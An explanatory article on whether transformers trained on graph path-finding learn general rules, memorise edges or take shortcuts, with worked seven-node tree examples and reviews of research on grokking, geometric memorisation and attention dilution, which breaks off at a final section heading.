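# Do transformers learn rules or memorise paths? Generalisation to unseen graphs

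## What it means to learn a rule for graphs

A graph consists of nodes and edges, where each edge links two nodes. Railway maps, family trees and the web all have this form. Two basic tasks on graphs are path-finding, or writing out a route from a start node to a goal node, and connectivity, or saying whether any route joins two nodes. Exact procedures for both have existed for decades and fit in a few lines of code.

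Researchers nevertheless train transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, to do these tasks because the tasks let them control the data. A program can generate millions of graphs, compute the right answer to every question, and decide exactly which graphs the network sees in training. Researchers can then investigate what a network has learned when it answers correctly. It may have learned a procedure that works on any graph, stored the routes it saw, or picked up some feature of the training graphs that happens to go with the right answer. On a carelessly chosen test, all three earn the same score.

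### A tree of seven nodes

In a directed graph, every edge points from a source node to a target node. A path is a sequence of nodes in which each node has an edge to the next. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) uses this definition for directed graphs of any shape. The distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them, and the diameter of a graph is the largest distance between any two connected nodes.

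A tree is a connected graph without loops, so exactly one path joins any two of its nodes. One node is the root, and the edges point away from it, from parent to child. A node without children is a leaf. Every node except the root has exactly one parent, so walking up from a leaf involves no choices. A parent can have several children, so walking down from the root means choosing one at every fork.

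Here is a tree with seven nodes and arbitrary labels:

```
        4
      /   \
     7     2
    / \   / \
   1   5 6   3
```

Its diameter, if one ignores the direction of the edges, is 4: the walk from 1 to 3 goes through 7, 4 and 2. The shape is a perfect binary tree, in which every node above the bottom row has two children and all leaves lie at the same depth. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, train transformers on larger trees of this kind. The network gets no picture. Its input is a list of edges in random order, together with the root and the goal:

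2→6, 4→7, 7→5, 4→2, 2→3, 7→1; root 4; goal 5

The simpler of the two tasks requires the network to write the path from the goal up to the root, which here is 5, 7, 4.

A lookup table can produce this answer without using the edge list. The graph has four leaves, so the table needs four entries: 1 gives 1, 7, 4; 5 gives 5, 7, 4; 6 gives 6, 2, 4; and 3 gives 3, 2, 4.

An edge-following procedure works backward from the goal to the root without using stored entries. At each step, it finds the edge whose target is the current node, writes down that edge's source, and makes the source the new current node. For example, it follows the edge 7→5 from 5 to 7, then the edge 4→7 from 7 to 4, which is the root.

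Both methods get all four leaves right on this tree, and no question about the tree can distinguish them. We can rename the nodes without changing the tree's shape. Ma and Sojoudi write such a relabelling as a permutation π of the node names, which turns each edge u→v into π(u)→π(v). Here, π sends 1 to 3, 2 to 5, 3 to 7, 4 to 1, 5 to 6, 6 to 2 and 7 to 4.

| | Original tree | Relabelled tree |
|---|---|---|
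| Edges | 2→6, 4→7, 7→5, 4→2, 2→3, 7→1 | 5→2, 1→4, 4→6, 1→5, 5→7, 4→3 |
| Root and goal | 4 and 5 | 1 and 6 |
| Correct path | 5, 7, 4 | 6, 4, 1 |
| Lookup table | 5, 7, 4 | 6, 2, 4 |
| Edge-following | 5, 7, 4 | 6, 4, 1 |

The stored path 6, 2, 4 needs the edges 2→6 and 4→2, and the new tree has neither. The table also fails for the other leaves, because its entry for 3 is wrong and it has no entries for 2 and 7.

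A bigger table could hold every labelling of this shape, since there are only 630 (7! orderings, divided by 8 because swapping the two children of a node changes nothing). Covering every tree and every goal would take 2,520 entries. Adding one more level, for 15 nodes in total, allows about ten billion labelled trees. Success on unseen trees is therefore stronger evidence against memorisation when training covered a smaller share of the possible trees. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a network on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes and tested it on 15,000 unseen ones. The network wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of them. Memorising whole trees cannot explain that score, though something cruder than a correct procedure still might.

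### How a transformer reads a graph

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. For text, the tokens are mostly fragments of words. *Understanding Transformer reasoning capabilities via graph algorithms* (Sanford and Fatemi, 2024) represents a graph with one token for each node name and a pair of tokens for each edge, followed by the question. The network replaces each token with a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and usually adds a second vector that marks the token's position.

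Attention lets the vector at one position draw on the vectors at others. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, set out the standard version. An attention head computes a query q at the current position, and a key k and a value v at every position in view, in each case by multiplying the vector there by a matrix of learned numbers. Roughly, the query expresses what the current position needs, the keys are what the head compares it with, and the values are what it passes on:

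weight of position t = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ/√d)

output = Σₜ (weight of position t) × vₜ

Here d is the length of the query vector. The first line is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. With six positions and equal scores, each position gets a weight of 1/6. If one score is 5 and the others are 0, that position gets about 97% of the weight; at a score of 10 it gets 99.98%. When one score is far enough above the others, the head almost copies the value of that one item. If that item is the edge that ends at the current node, the head has followed one edge.

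A layer can have several heads working in parallel, usually followed by a small feed-forward network. Most transformers stack several layers, each working on the vectors updated by the layer below. Brinkmann and colleagues' network has six layers with one head each, and they found that after the first layer it moves up the tree from the goal one level per layer.

The network's weights are the numbers it learns, and they start at zero or at random values. A loss function measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct ones. Gradient descent computes the direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves the weight a small step that way, and repeats. Because the loss depends only on the outputs, a stored table and a procedure that give the same outputs on the training set have the same loss there, so something other than the loss must determine which one the network learns.

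These networks write one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps that it can read before it answers. The path from goal to root serves as its own chain of thought, because once the network has written 7, it only has to find the parent of 7. Writing the path from root to goal is harder. The path from root 4 to goal 5 begins with 7, but the information needed to choose between the edges 4→7 and 4→2 is at the far end of the tree. Brinkmann and colleagues' network has to work back from the goal inside its layers before it writes a step. Yang and colleagues have theirs write the path backwards first and then reverse it, and a single layer with two heads is enough for this.

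### In the prompt or in the weights

In the seven-node example, the prompt lists the edges, so each question can use a different graph, and an unseen graph is one that did not occur in training. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, contrast this format with one that gives only the start and the goal. The model must then get the edges from its weights, and every example uses the same graph. Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, trained networks in this second format on a single directed graph and tested them on pairs of start and goal nodes that were absent from the training data. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, used graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, trained on every edge, and held back the complete paths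 to some of the leaves.

Those tests use unseen paths in a graph stored in the weights. They cannot test unseen graphs, because a graph in the weights provides no evidence about any other graph. After a relabelling, node 6 has new neighbours, and nothing in the prompt reveals them. Success still takes more than recitation. The networks of Noroozizadeh and colleagues chose the correct first step on held-back paths with up to 100% accuracy, which they could not easily have done by looking up single edges. Storage in the weights does not always lead to rote behaviour, either. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) had small transformers classify artificial stimuli. The networks applied a simple rule to information from training, but went by overall resemblance when the examples were in the prompt.

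Listing the edges in the prompt does not guarantee a clean test either. Dai and colleagues drew all their prompts from subgraphs of one ten-node graph. When they trained on only 0.1% of the data, the network kept writing paths whose edges existed in the parent graph but not in the prompt. To rule this out, an experimenter has to draw new node labels for each prompt.

### Rule, memorisation and shortcut

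Correct answers alone do not reveal how a network reached them, so useful definitions consider what happens when the input changes. Memorisation means that the weights store particular edges, paths or answers from training and the network reproduces them. The sign of memorisation is that the answer stays the same when the graph changes.

A rule is a procedure, stored in the model's weights, that computes the right answer from the input graph for any graph in a stated class. If p is the only correct path in G, then the answer for the relabelled graph π(G) must be π(p), and shuffling the edge list must leave the answer unchanged. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies the same logic to mathematical word problems, where a memorising model should tend to keep its old answer after a small edit that changes the meaning, and may fail on a paraphrase that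 preserves it.

A model that uses a shortcut relies on a cue that predicts the answer on the training graphs, instead of following a correct procedure. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as strategies that work on new data from the same source as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically. Their toy network distinguished stars from moons by their location in the image, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the shape.

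The seven-node tree also allows a shortcut. If every training tree has that shape and every goal is a leaf, every correct path has three nodes and ends at the root, which the prompt names. A network could find the goal's parent and then write down the root. This works under any relabelling, but on a deeper tree it leaves out a node. "Parent, then root" is therefore a correct rule for seven-node trees alone, and a shortcut only when the stated class includes deeper trees. The claim that a network "works on unseen graphs" means little unless it specifies which graphs, because a new labelling, a new shape, a larger size and a longer path are different tests.

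Following a rule also requires some memorised facts. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, point out that someone who adds 42 and 57 digit by digit still has to know that 2 + 7 is 9. They count a model's reasoning as rule-based if the basic facts it needs are finite in number and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them. Edge-following easily meets this criterion because the network must learn to recognise each node name wherever it appears, which is one fact per name. But it cannot recognise a name that never occurred in training. Even the guarantee that Yang and colleagues prove for unseen trees covers only trees whose labels come from the training vocabulary.

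One network can combine these behaviours. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition with 5% of the sums wrong. The networks learned to reproduce the wrong sums and still added correctly on new problems. On the corrupted problems, the researchers could read the correct leading digit from a middle layer about half the time, although the final output was the memorised wrong digit. The tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues also combines behaviours. When a path is too long for its other mechanisms, it checks whether the children of the current node are leaves and makes an informed guess.

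There are three separate questions about any such network: what it computes, why training settled on that computation, and how well the computation works on graphs unlike those used in training. Sanford and Fatemi distinguish capacity, the functions an architecture can represent, from learnability, whether training finds them from a relatively small number of examples. The gap between capacity and learnability can be wide. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to judge connectivity on random graphs of 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but they got almost no graphs entirely right when the graphs consisted of two separate ten-node chains. Yet the paper's theory, which covers a simplified transformer, implies that two layers are enough for chains of that length.

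## How a transformer memorises a graph

A transformer that has to answer questions about a graph from its weights may store single edges, fragments of routes, or something closer to a map. The form of storage determines which unseen questions it can answer.

### Edges and observed routes

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directed graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. Each training example gave the start, the goal and then a route between them. At test time the network received only the start and the goal and had to generate a valid route.

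Someone doing this by hand would want two tables. The adjacency matrix marks every pair of nodes with an edge between them, and the reachability matrix marks every pair with a route of any length. At each node, one looks for a neighbour that can still reach the goal, steps to it and repeats. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and one head can carry out this procedure, provided its vectors are about as long as the graph has nodes. The head attends only to the goal, and its value weights hold the reachability table. The feed-forward weights hold the adjacency table. In simplified form, each candidate for the next node gets the score

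score(next) = M(current, next) + V(goal, next)

where M is the feed-forward table and V is the value table. A neighbour that can reach the goal scores highly in both.

The tables fit, but training does not fill in the second one, V, correctly. For a goal j and a node k, the gradient for the entry V(j, k) is the total probability the network gives to k as the next node on training paths to j, minus the number of times k did come next. Gradient descent lowers the entry whenever this difference is positive. The softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so if j occurs as a goal but k never came next on the way there, the difference stays positive and the entry keeps falling, whether or not k can reach j. The same happens in M, where it does no harm as long as every edge occurs in training. But V ends up with only "observed" reachability, meaning that it marks k for goal j if some training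 path to j passed through k after its start.

For example, suppose the training data for the seven-node tree includes each edge as its own path, plus the full routes from root 4 to leaves 1, 6 and 3. The model is then tested on the route from 4 to 5.

| Candidate next node | Edge from 4 seen in training | Seen after the start of a training path to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no |
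| 5 | no | yes |

No candidate scores in both columns. Training included the edges 4→7 and 7→5, but the only training path to 5 started at 7, so training lowered V(5, 7) as well as V(5, 2). The network either chooses between 7 and 2 without useful information about the goal, or jumps to 5 along an edge that does not exist.

The theory covers a simplified transformer, but full transformers behaved in much the same way. They put almost all their attention on the goal, and their weights for reachable pairs whose reachability was not observed in training were close to those for unreachable pairs. Wang and colleagues grouped test pairs by "degree". A pair has degree 0 if a training path to the goal passed through the start, degree 1 if one passed through a neighbour of the start, and degree 2 if the nearest such node is two steps from the start. Our question about 4 and 5 has degree 2. Accuracy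 fell sharply from degree 2 upward, and the drop remained even with six layers of six heads each.

The training objective is part of the problem. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trains the network to predict the node after next as well as the next node. An extra "transfer" layer turns the scores for the next node into scores for the following one, and so learns which node leads to which. Suppose k leads to m, and training paths to the goal pass through m but never through k. If the network gives m too little probability as the node after next, the correction passes back through the transfer layer and raises V(goal, k). The network thus learns that the goal is reachable from k, even though no training path contained that relation.

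Zhong and colleagues tested this on random 100-node graphs. The training set included every edge and 10% of the connected pairs. Their strongest two-node versions also feed the true next node to the transfer layer and build that layer from a small transformer.

| Accuracy by degree of the test pair | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next node only | 92.6% | 86.6% | 63.8% | 30.8% |
| Next two nodes, standard design | 92.0% | 85.5% | 66.4% | 36.1% |
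| Next two nodes, both additions (six-layer transfer) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 72.6% | 43.8% |

The gain is modest, and the same correction can strengthen false edges in M, though these stayed weak. On 300-node graphs with vectors of length 120, standard two-node training lowered degree-2 accuracy from 56% to 50%. It beat the baseline again only with longer vectors.

### Stored facts that cannot be chained

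In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found a similar barrier with labelled edges. Their graph linked 2,000 entities through facts like "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". A composition question asks for the birth year of Barack's wife, and the network has to answer without writing "Michelle" first. The training data included every fact and many of the two-step conclusions that follow from 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only as individual facts, not as part of any two-step conclusion.

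After 14,000 training steps the network had fitted its training data, but it correctly answered at most 9% of the unseen questions built from the 95%. After roughly fifty times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking. On questions built from the isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

The researchers traced the cause by swapping internal activations between inputs and checking whether the answer changed. The lower layers of the eight-layer network look up the first fact and produce the middle entity, and the upper layers then look up the second fact. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact. Training creates that copy only for facts that serve as the second step of some training question. The isolated facts are stored only in the lower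 layers, so the second lookup cannot use them.

Comparison questions, such as which of two people is older, avoid this problem because the network can look up both ages at once in the same lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough. The grokked network also succeeded on these questions when they involved isolated facts. When the researchers made layers share weights, the network got better at composing isolated facts too, which supports their diagnosis.

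They also proposed that the late jump occurs because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, eventually favours the more compact two-stage lookup. Storing every conclusion separately takes more room as conclusions multiply, while the lookup never needs more than two copies of a fact. In line with this, grokking came sooner when training contained more conclusions per fact, and enlarging the dataset while keeping that ratio fixed made no difference.

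*Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) applied this to questions based on Wikipedia. The dataset had about 0.5 conclusions per fact, while the paper gives 3.6 as a rough minimum for grokking. The researchers used a language model to invent more facts and conclusions, and a small GPT-2 model then reached accuracies of up to 95–100%. Even false additions could help, apparently because the network had to use the relations to fit them. The added data makes more facts part of some chain during training, but the network still needs a second copy.

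### Embeddings that work like a map

Both lines of work suggest that an edge seen only in isolation is of little use in a longer chain. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found an exception. Their main test graph is a path-star, a root with many separate arms of equal length. The networks trained on every edge, in both directions, and on the routes to 75% of the leaves. They then had to name the first node on the route to one of the remaining leaves. In the strictest version, route training covered only this first node, so the later steps could not help. The high accuracies reported earlier for held-back paths include this version, on arms of up to ten edges.

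A network that stores separate edges would have to look up the leaf's predecessor, then that node's predecessor, and so on up to ten times before writing anything. Training gives no feedback on the lookups in between, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the time needed to learn such a chain should grow exponentially with its length. When they froze the embeddings, which forces the network to store edges as lookups, it did fail. (With the edges in the prompt, ordinary next-token training fails on path-stars as well, for reasons that belong with shortcuts.)

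They distinguish two ways to store a graph. Write Φ(u) for the embedding of node u:

associative: score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

geometric: score(u, v) = Φ(u)·Φ(v)

In associative storage, the embeddings are arbitrary labels and the matrix W holds the list of edges. In geometric storage, the arrangement of the embeddings replaces this list. Nodes a few steps apart have embeddings that point in similar directions, even if those nodes never occurred together in training. If all the nodes of an arm cluster together, the network can replace ten lookups with one comparison, which finds the neighbour of the root whose embedding best matches the leaf's.

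Measurements of the trained embeddings showed this clustering. It appeared even in networks trained only on edges, and after brief further training on first nodes, these networks were highly accurate on unseen arms.

Edges alone can yield distances because powers of the adjacency matrix A count walks between nodes. The entries of A² count two-step walks, those of A³ count three-step walks, and so on. Repeated multiplication amplifies the leading eigenvectors of A, which are broad patterns with similar values on nearby nodes, while finer patterns fade. A network that stores A mainly through those leading patterns therefore keeps the long-range layout but blurs individual edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed this in a two-layer network that has no room for a separate edge list. Transformer embeddings looked similar but less tidy, and the researchers conjecture that transformers also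 use some associative storage.

It is an open question why a transformer learns the map rather than the lookup. Lack of capacity is not the reason, because the same architectures can store the edges associatively. The map is not easier to find either. On tiny graphs, gradient descent built the lookup in two steps and needed about a hundred to build the map. For sparse graphs such as path-stars, the map is also not appreciably more compact.

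The ALPINE analysis by Wang and colleagues could not have predicted any of this, because its simplified network gives each node a separate, fixed axis, so the embeddings cannot change. Their full networks had trainable embeddings but still failed to learn unobserved reachability. One possible reason is that their edges ran in only one direction, whereas Noroozizadeh and colleagues needed both directions on large graphs. The graph shapes and network sizes also differed. A rough map is enough to tell which arm a leaf belongs to but not to find a particular person's birth year, which may explain the composition failure.

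Geometric storage still counts as memorisation in the sense used here, because relabelling the nodes would make the map useless. But the network also combines edges it learned separately, which most people would accept as a kind of reasoning.

### Routes that collapse into edges

Blurring can also produce errors. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai and colleagues trained networks on paths from fixed graphs of 1,000 nodes divided into communities, with dense connections within communities and sparse ones between them. The prompt gave only the start and the goal, and an answer counted as correct only if every edge in it existed. As training went on, accuracy rose to nearly perfect and then declined, from 1.00 to 0.98 with ten communities and from 0.97 to 0.85 with fifty.

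The researchers call this path compression. The network skips part of the route and writes an edge that does not exist, most often to a node three steps ahead. It tends to jump towards nodes with many outgoing edges and leave out the bridge nodes that connect communities. Adding layers did not prevent the decline, which appeared in three model architectures.

Their proposed explanation is co-occurrence. A node three steps ahead appears in many of the same training paths as the current node, so the network learns an association between them as well as between direct neighbours. Where the true next node is rare and the later one is common, the longer-range association can outweigh the direct one. This looks a lot like a drawback of geometric storage, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn may create false associations, but it remains a conjecture that the two effects share a cause.

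Further training repaired part of the damage. From checkpoints with accuracies of 0.85, 0.75 and 0.68, supervised fine-tuning recovered up to about 0.2 in accuracy but became unstable on the most compressed network, while reinforcement learning recovered up to about 0.3. A low loss does not prevent this damage. When Dai and colleagues turned paths into short stories about named people and trained language models on them, the models followed the relationships most completely early in training and did worse after the loss had settled.

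### Remembered edges against edges in the prompt

Memory can interfere even when the prompt lists all the edges a model needs. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) gave small GPT-2 models prompts that each listed a subgraph of at most ten nodes, drawn from a single hidden "backbone" graph. They scored the answers in several ways. Local accuracy requires every edge in the answer to be in the prompt, while "exist" accuracy requires only that every edge be somewhere in the backbone. Global accuracy measures whether the model can find a route through the backbone when given only a start and a goal.

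On a ten-node backbone, global accuracy reached 100% early in training, while local accuracy was still climbing. The models learned the whole hidden graph before they learned to keep to the part given in the prompt. This makes sense because the backbone's edges recur across thousands of prompts, while the absence of an edge matters only in the prompts that omit it.

A backbone of 50 nodes was harder to memorise, and local accuracy rose faster on it. Exist accuracy was even higher, so some answers used remembered edges that were missing from the prompt. These models had trained only on paths of three to five edges, yet they produced valid paths of more than ten. A ten-node subgraph cannot contain a path that long unless it repeats nodes, so the edges must have come from the weights. The reported length is a maximum, so it is unclear how often long paths were correct. Because the training examples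 were shortest paths, the long paths also suggest that the models were following familiar edges without keeping the route short.

The researchers used circuit tracing, which replaces parts of a network with simpler, more readable components and tracks which of them contribute to an output. They found two processes in the same models. In "token merging", the model combines edges from the prompt. For example, to choose 5 on the way from 4 to 7, it combines the listed edges 4–5 and 5–7. In "structural memorisation", the model recalls edges from its weights. Given a single node from a 3,000-node backbone, a model could output that node's neighbours with high precision. In a model with longer vectors, the embedding layer alone held all of those neighbours. A good score on prompts like these may therefore reflect both the use of edges in the prompt and the recall of memorised ones.

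Dai and colleagues (2026) call the intrusion of remembered edges "path reuse" and show that it depends on the amount of data. Their ten-node graph had 225,808 subgraphs, which yielded almost four million training examples. Trained on 20% of these, the network first learned the parent graph and later learned to follow the prompt. In the 0.1% run described earlier, it never learned to follow the prompt, although its training and validation losses both kept falling.

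### Remembering a shape without the names

Giving the nodes new names in every example leaves no hidden graph to memorise, but a network can still memorise the graph's shape. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on walks through four-by-four grids. Each sequence used new two-letter names for the nodes and gave the compass direction of each move. The models had to get the names from the prompt, but the grid layout was the same in every sequence.

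A model trained on random walks to predict the next valid move got 98.3% of steps right on unseen five-by-five grids. A second model first saw a walk that visited all 16 nodes exactly once, then had to write a shortest path between two of them. It did this perfectly, but on five-by-five grids it found only 3.6% of the straight paths from one edge to the opposite edge. It also failed completely when the initial walk had a different length.

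Those percentages are not directly comparable, because naming one legal move is much easier than planning a whole route. A third model gives a fairer comparison. Baumgartner and colleagues trained the shortest-path model further on the same task, this time with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as the introduction. Its score on the straight paths rose to 78%, though it averaged only 42% across all paths on five-by-five grids. More varied exploration in the prompt helped, though some of the gain may be due to the extra training.

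The models differ more clearly in their internals. In the random-walk model, a linear readout could recover each node's grid coordinates from the eighth layer. When the researchers erased the earlier compass directions at the input to that layer or a later one, the model still completed loops of 4 to 12 moves perfectly. By then it had converted the walk into positions and no longer needed the directions. Both shortest-path models still depended on the directions through all twelve layers. The extra training had made the third model more flexible but had not given it the same kind of map.

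## How attention can follow edges in any tree

Yang and colleagues constructed a one-layer, single-head transformer that follows a tree's edges from goal to root. Its weights don't store edges or routes from any tree.

### One head, one edge per step

The transformer receives each edge as a column with two slots, one for the parent's embedding and one for the child's. Two extra columns mark the root and the goal. For the seven-node tree with root 4 and goal 5, the input looks like this:

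| | 2→6 | 4→7 | 7→5 | 4→2 | 2→3 | 7→1 | Root | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent slot | 2 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | empty | 5 |
| Child slot | 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | empty |
| Score when the current node is 5 | 0 | 0 | α | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The current node is the one in the parent slot of the last column, which at the start is the goal, 5. The head makes its query from that slot and its keys from the child slots of all the columns:

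score of a column = (child slot)ᵀ B (current node)

B is the only trained matrix. The value of a column is the column itself, so if 7→5 gets nearly all the weight, the output is nearly a copy of that column. The network appends the output to its input. The last column now has 7 in its parent slot, so 7 becomes the current node and the next step finds 4→7. After two steps, the new columns have 7 and then 4 in their parent slots, which completes the path from 5 to the root.

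For this to work, each name has to match itself and nothing else. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the embeddings of all the node names in the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues require that

AᵀBA = αI

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entry in row i and column j is the score when the child slot holds i and the current node is j. It equals α if i and j are the same name and 0 if they are not, so α is the strength of a match. A suitable B exists for every α as long as the embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that no embedding is a weighted sum of the others. If each name has its own axis, B is simply α times the identity.

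In the ALPINE analysis, the table entry for 4 and 7 was high because the graph had an edge from 4 to 7. Here that entry is zero for every tree, and the weights only match each node with itself. All the edges come from the prompt. Renaming the nodes reorders the rows and columns of αI in the same way, which leaves the matrix unchanged, so the model gives the same answer with the nodes renamed. Shuffling the edge list doesn't change the answer, because the head adds up the columns without using their positions.

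The number of children does not matter, since the head searches the child slots and each node appears there exactly once. The construction relies on no other property of trees. If 7 had two parents, two columns would score α and the output would be an even mixture of both. Any mixture is an error in a tree, where only one parent is correct, but some other networks use mixtures. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) gives a two-layer construction that deliberately feeds back a mixture of all the nodes reached so far to decide which of two candidates the root can reach. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how a simplified network of this kind trains, and finds that the strength of its matches stays bounded, which keeps several branches under consideration.

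### Why a correct rule can fail on a larger tree

The softmax always leaves some weight on the wrong columns. With n columns, of which one scores α and the rest score 0,

weight of the correct edge = e^α / (e^α + n − 1)

| Nodes in the tree | Columns | Weight at α = 5 | Weight at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 0.955 | 0.9997 |
| 63 | 64 | 0.70 | 0.997 |
| 1,023 | 1,024 | 0.13 | 0.96 |

Each wrong column gets very little weight, but a larger tree has more wrong columns. To keep 99% of the weight on the correct edge, α has to be about 6.5 for 8 columns, 8.7 for 64 and 11.5 for 1,024. It must grow with the logarithm of n, so no fixed value is enough for every tree.

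Other designs can need a different rate of growth. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the rate depends on how many competitors score close to the maximum, which explains the conflicting laws in earlier work, from √(log n) to (log n)². In the tree construction, every wrong column scores α below the correct one, so the rate is log n.

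Dilution also occurs in other designs. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if all scores stay between fixed bounds, every attention weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n. They also prove that the scores have such bounds in any transformer with a finite vocabulary and fixed weights. When the language model Gemma 2B read about 4,000 tokens of code, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7. A head with that gap can put at most about 7% of its weight on any one token. A head with the widest gap, 14.8, could put more than 99% on one token.

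The errors also compound from step to step. Yang and colleagues' network appends its raw output vector, not a clean node name, so a blurred output becomes a blurred query. If only 70% of the vector for the current node is the right node, the correct edge scores roughly 0.7α instead of α. In a perfect binary tree with 63 nodes, the climb from a leaf to the root takes five steps, and the arithmetic gives these weights for the correct edge:

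| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 5 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| α = 10 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

At α = 5 the attention is almost uniform by the fourth step. Both rows use the same procedure, which is correct for every tree in the sense that it treats all labels and shapes alike, but at α = 5 the attention isn't sharp enough. Yang and colleagues' theorem on unseen trees requires longer training, and so a larger α, for larger trees. Their goal-to-root experiments don't test this problem, because the training trees used all 31 available names and no test tree could be larger.

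Choosing a single name after each step would stop errors from building up. After the first step at α = 5, the correct parent makes up 71% of the parent slot in the output and no other node reaches 1%, so taking the strongest name restores a clean query. Another node would need about 150 children to have a larger share than the correct parent. Language models normally choose a token at each generation step, but within a single pass each layer passes an unrounded vector to the next, so errors can build up in a network that climbs the tree without writing out each node.

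In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) found both kinds of failure in trained networks. One network learned to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16, but its accuracy fell to 42% on sets of 4,096. With the same weights but zero temperature, which replaces the softmax average with a strict maximum, it was right on at least 99.96% of sets at every size tested. The network had therefore learned the right comparisons, and the averaging caused the errors. In networks that repeat one layer many times, small errors also carried over from one repetition to the next. On depth-first search, the right parent's lead over a wrong one shrank deeper in the search tree until the network output the wrong parent.

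Veličković and colleagues warn that sharpening a transformer's attention after training can lower its accuracy, because on large inputs the wrong item may have the highest score. Testing at zero temperature therefore helps to identify the fault. If accuracy returns, the scores were right and the softmax blurred them. Otherwise, the network has a deeper problem than dilution.

### From root to goal with two heads

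The same trick does not work downwards, because every fork produces a tie. For example, a head that searched the parent slots for 4 would give 4→7 and 4→2 the same score.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained a two-layer transformer on random binary trees of 16 nodes and counted an answer as correct only if the whole path was right. The model reached 99.7% accuracy from leaf to root after two passes through the training data, but only 54% from root to leaf after fifty, even though some of those paths contain few forks.

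Yang and colleagues avoid the tie by having the network write the path twice, first upwards and then downwards. Each column gets a third slot with a stage tag, either "backward" or "forward". The edges and the root marker in the prompt carry the forward tag, and the goal marker carries the backward tag. The current node now sits in the lower slot of the last column. One head, the path head, selects a column and copies it with its two node slots swapped. The other, the stage head, supplies the tag. For goal 5, the four steps are:

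| Step | Current node and stage | Column the path head selects | New column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, backward | 7→5 from the prompt | 5, 7, backward |
| 2 | 7, backward | 4→7 from the prompt | 7, 4, backward |
| 3 | 4, backward | 7, 4 from step 2 | 4, 7, forward |
| 4 | 7, forward | 5, 7 from step 1 | 7, 5, forward |

The last two columns give the path from root to goal: 4, 7, 5.

The path head still matches the current node against the lower slots, with strength α. It also subtracts points from columns with an empty upper slot, so that it doesn't attend to the markers, and adds a bonus that depends on the stage. On the way up, the bonus goes to columns with the forward tag, which are the edges in the prompt. On the way down, it goes to columns with the backward tag, which are the steps the network wrote while climbing. The bonus is necessary at step 4, where the original edge 4→7, the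 column from step 1 and the column from step 3 all have 7 in the lower slot. Only the column from step 1 leads down to 5, and it is the only one of the three with the backward tag.

The stage head has to detect when the climb is over. It gives a column one point for an empty upper slot and one point for having the current node in the lower slot. It then adds less than half a point if the column's tag matches the current stage, or subtracts the same amount if it doesn't. During the climb, columns with the backward tag score highest, so the stage doesn't change. At node 4, the root marker earns both full points, because its upper slot is empty and its lower slot holds 4. These points outweigh the penalty for its tag, so the head copies "forward" and the direction changes. The switch depends on which node the prompt marks as the root, so the network doesn't need to count steps or compute the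 depth of the tree.

These extra terms make dilution worse. When the penalty and bonus are close to the values reached in training, the path head's score for the correct column at the root is only α/2 higher than its scores for the edges in the prompt. On a tree of 63 nodes, the correct column then gets an attention weight of about 0.70 at α = 10, the same as at α = 5 on the simpler task.

### Climbing without writing the steps

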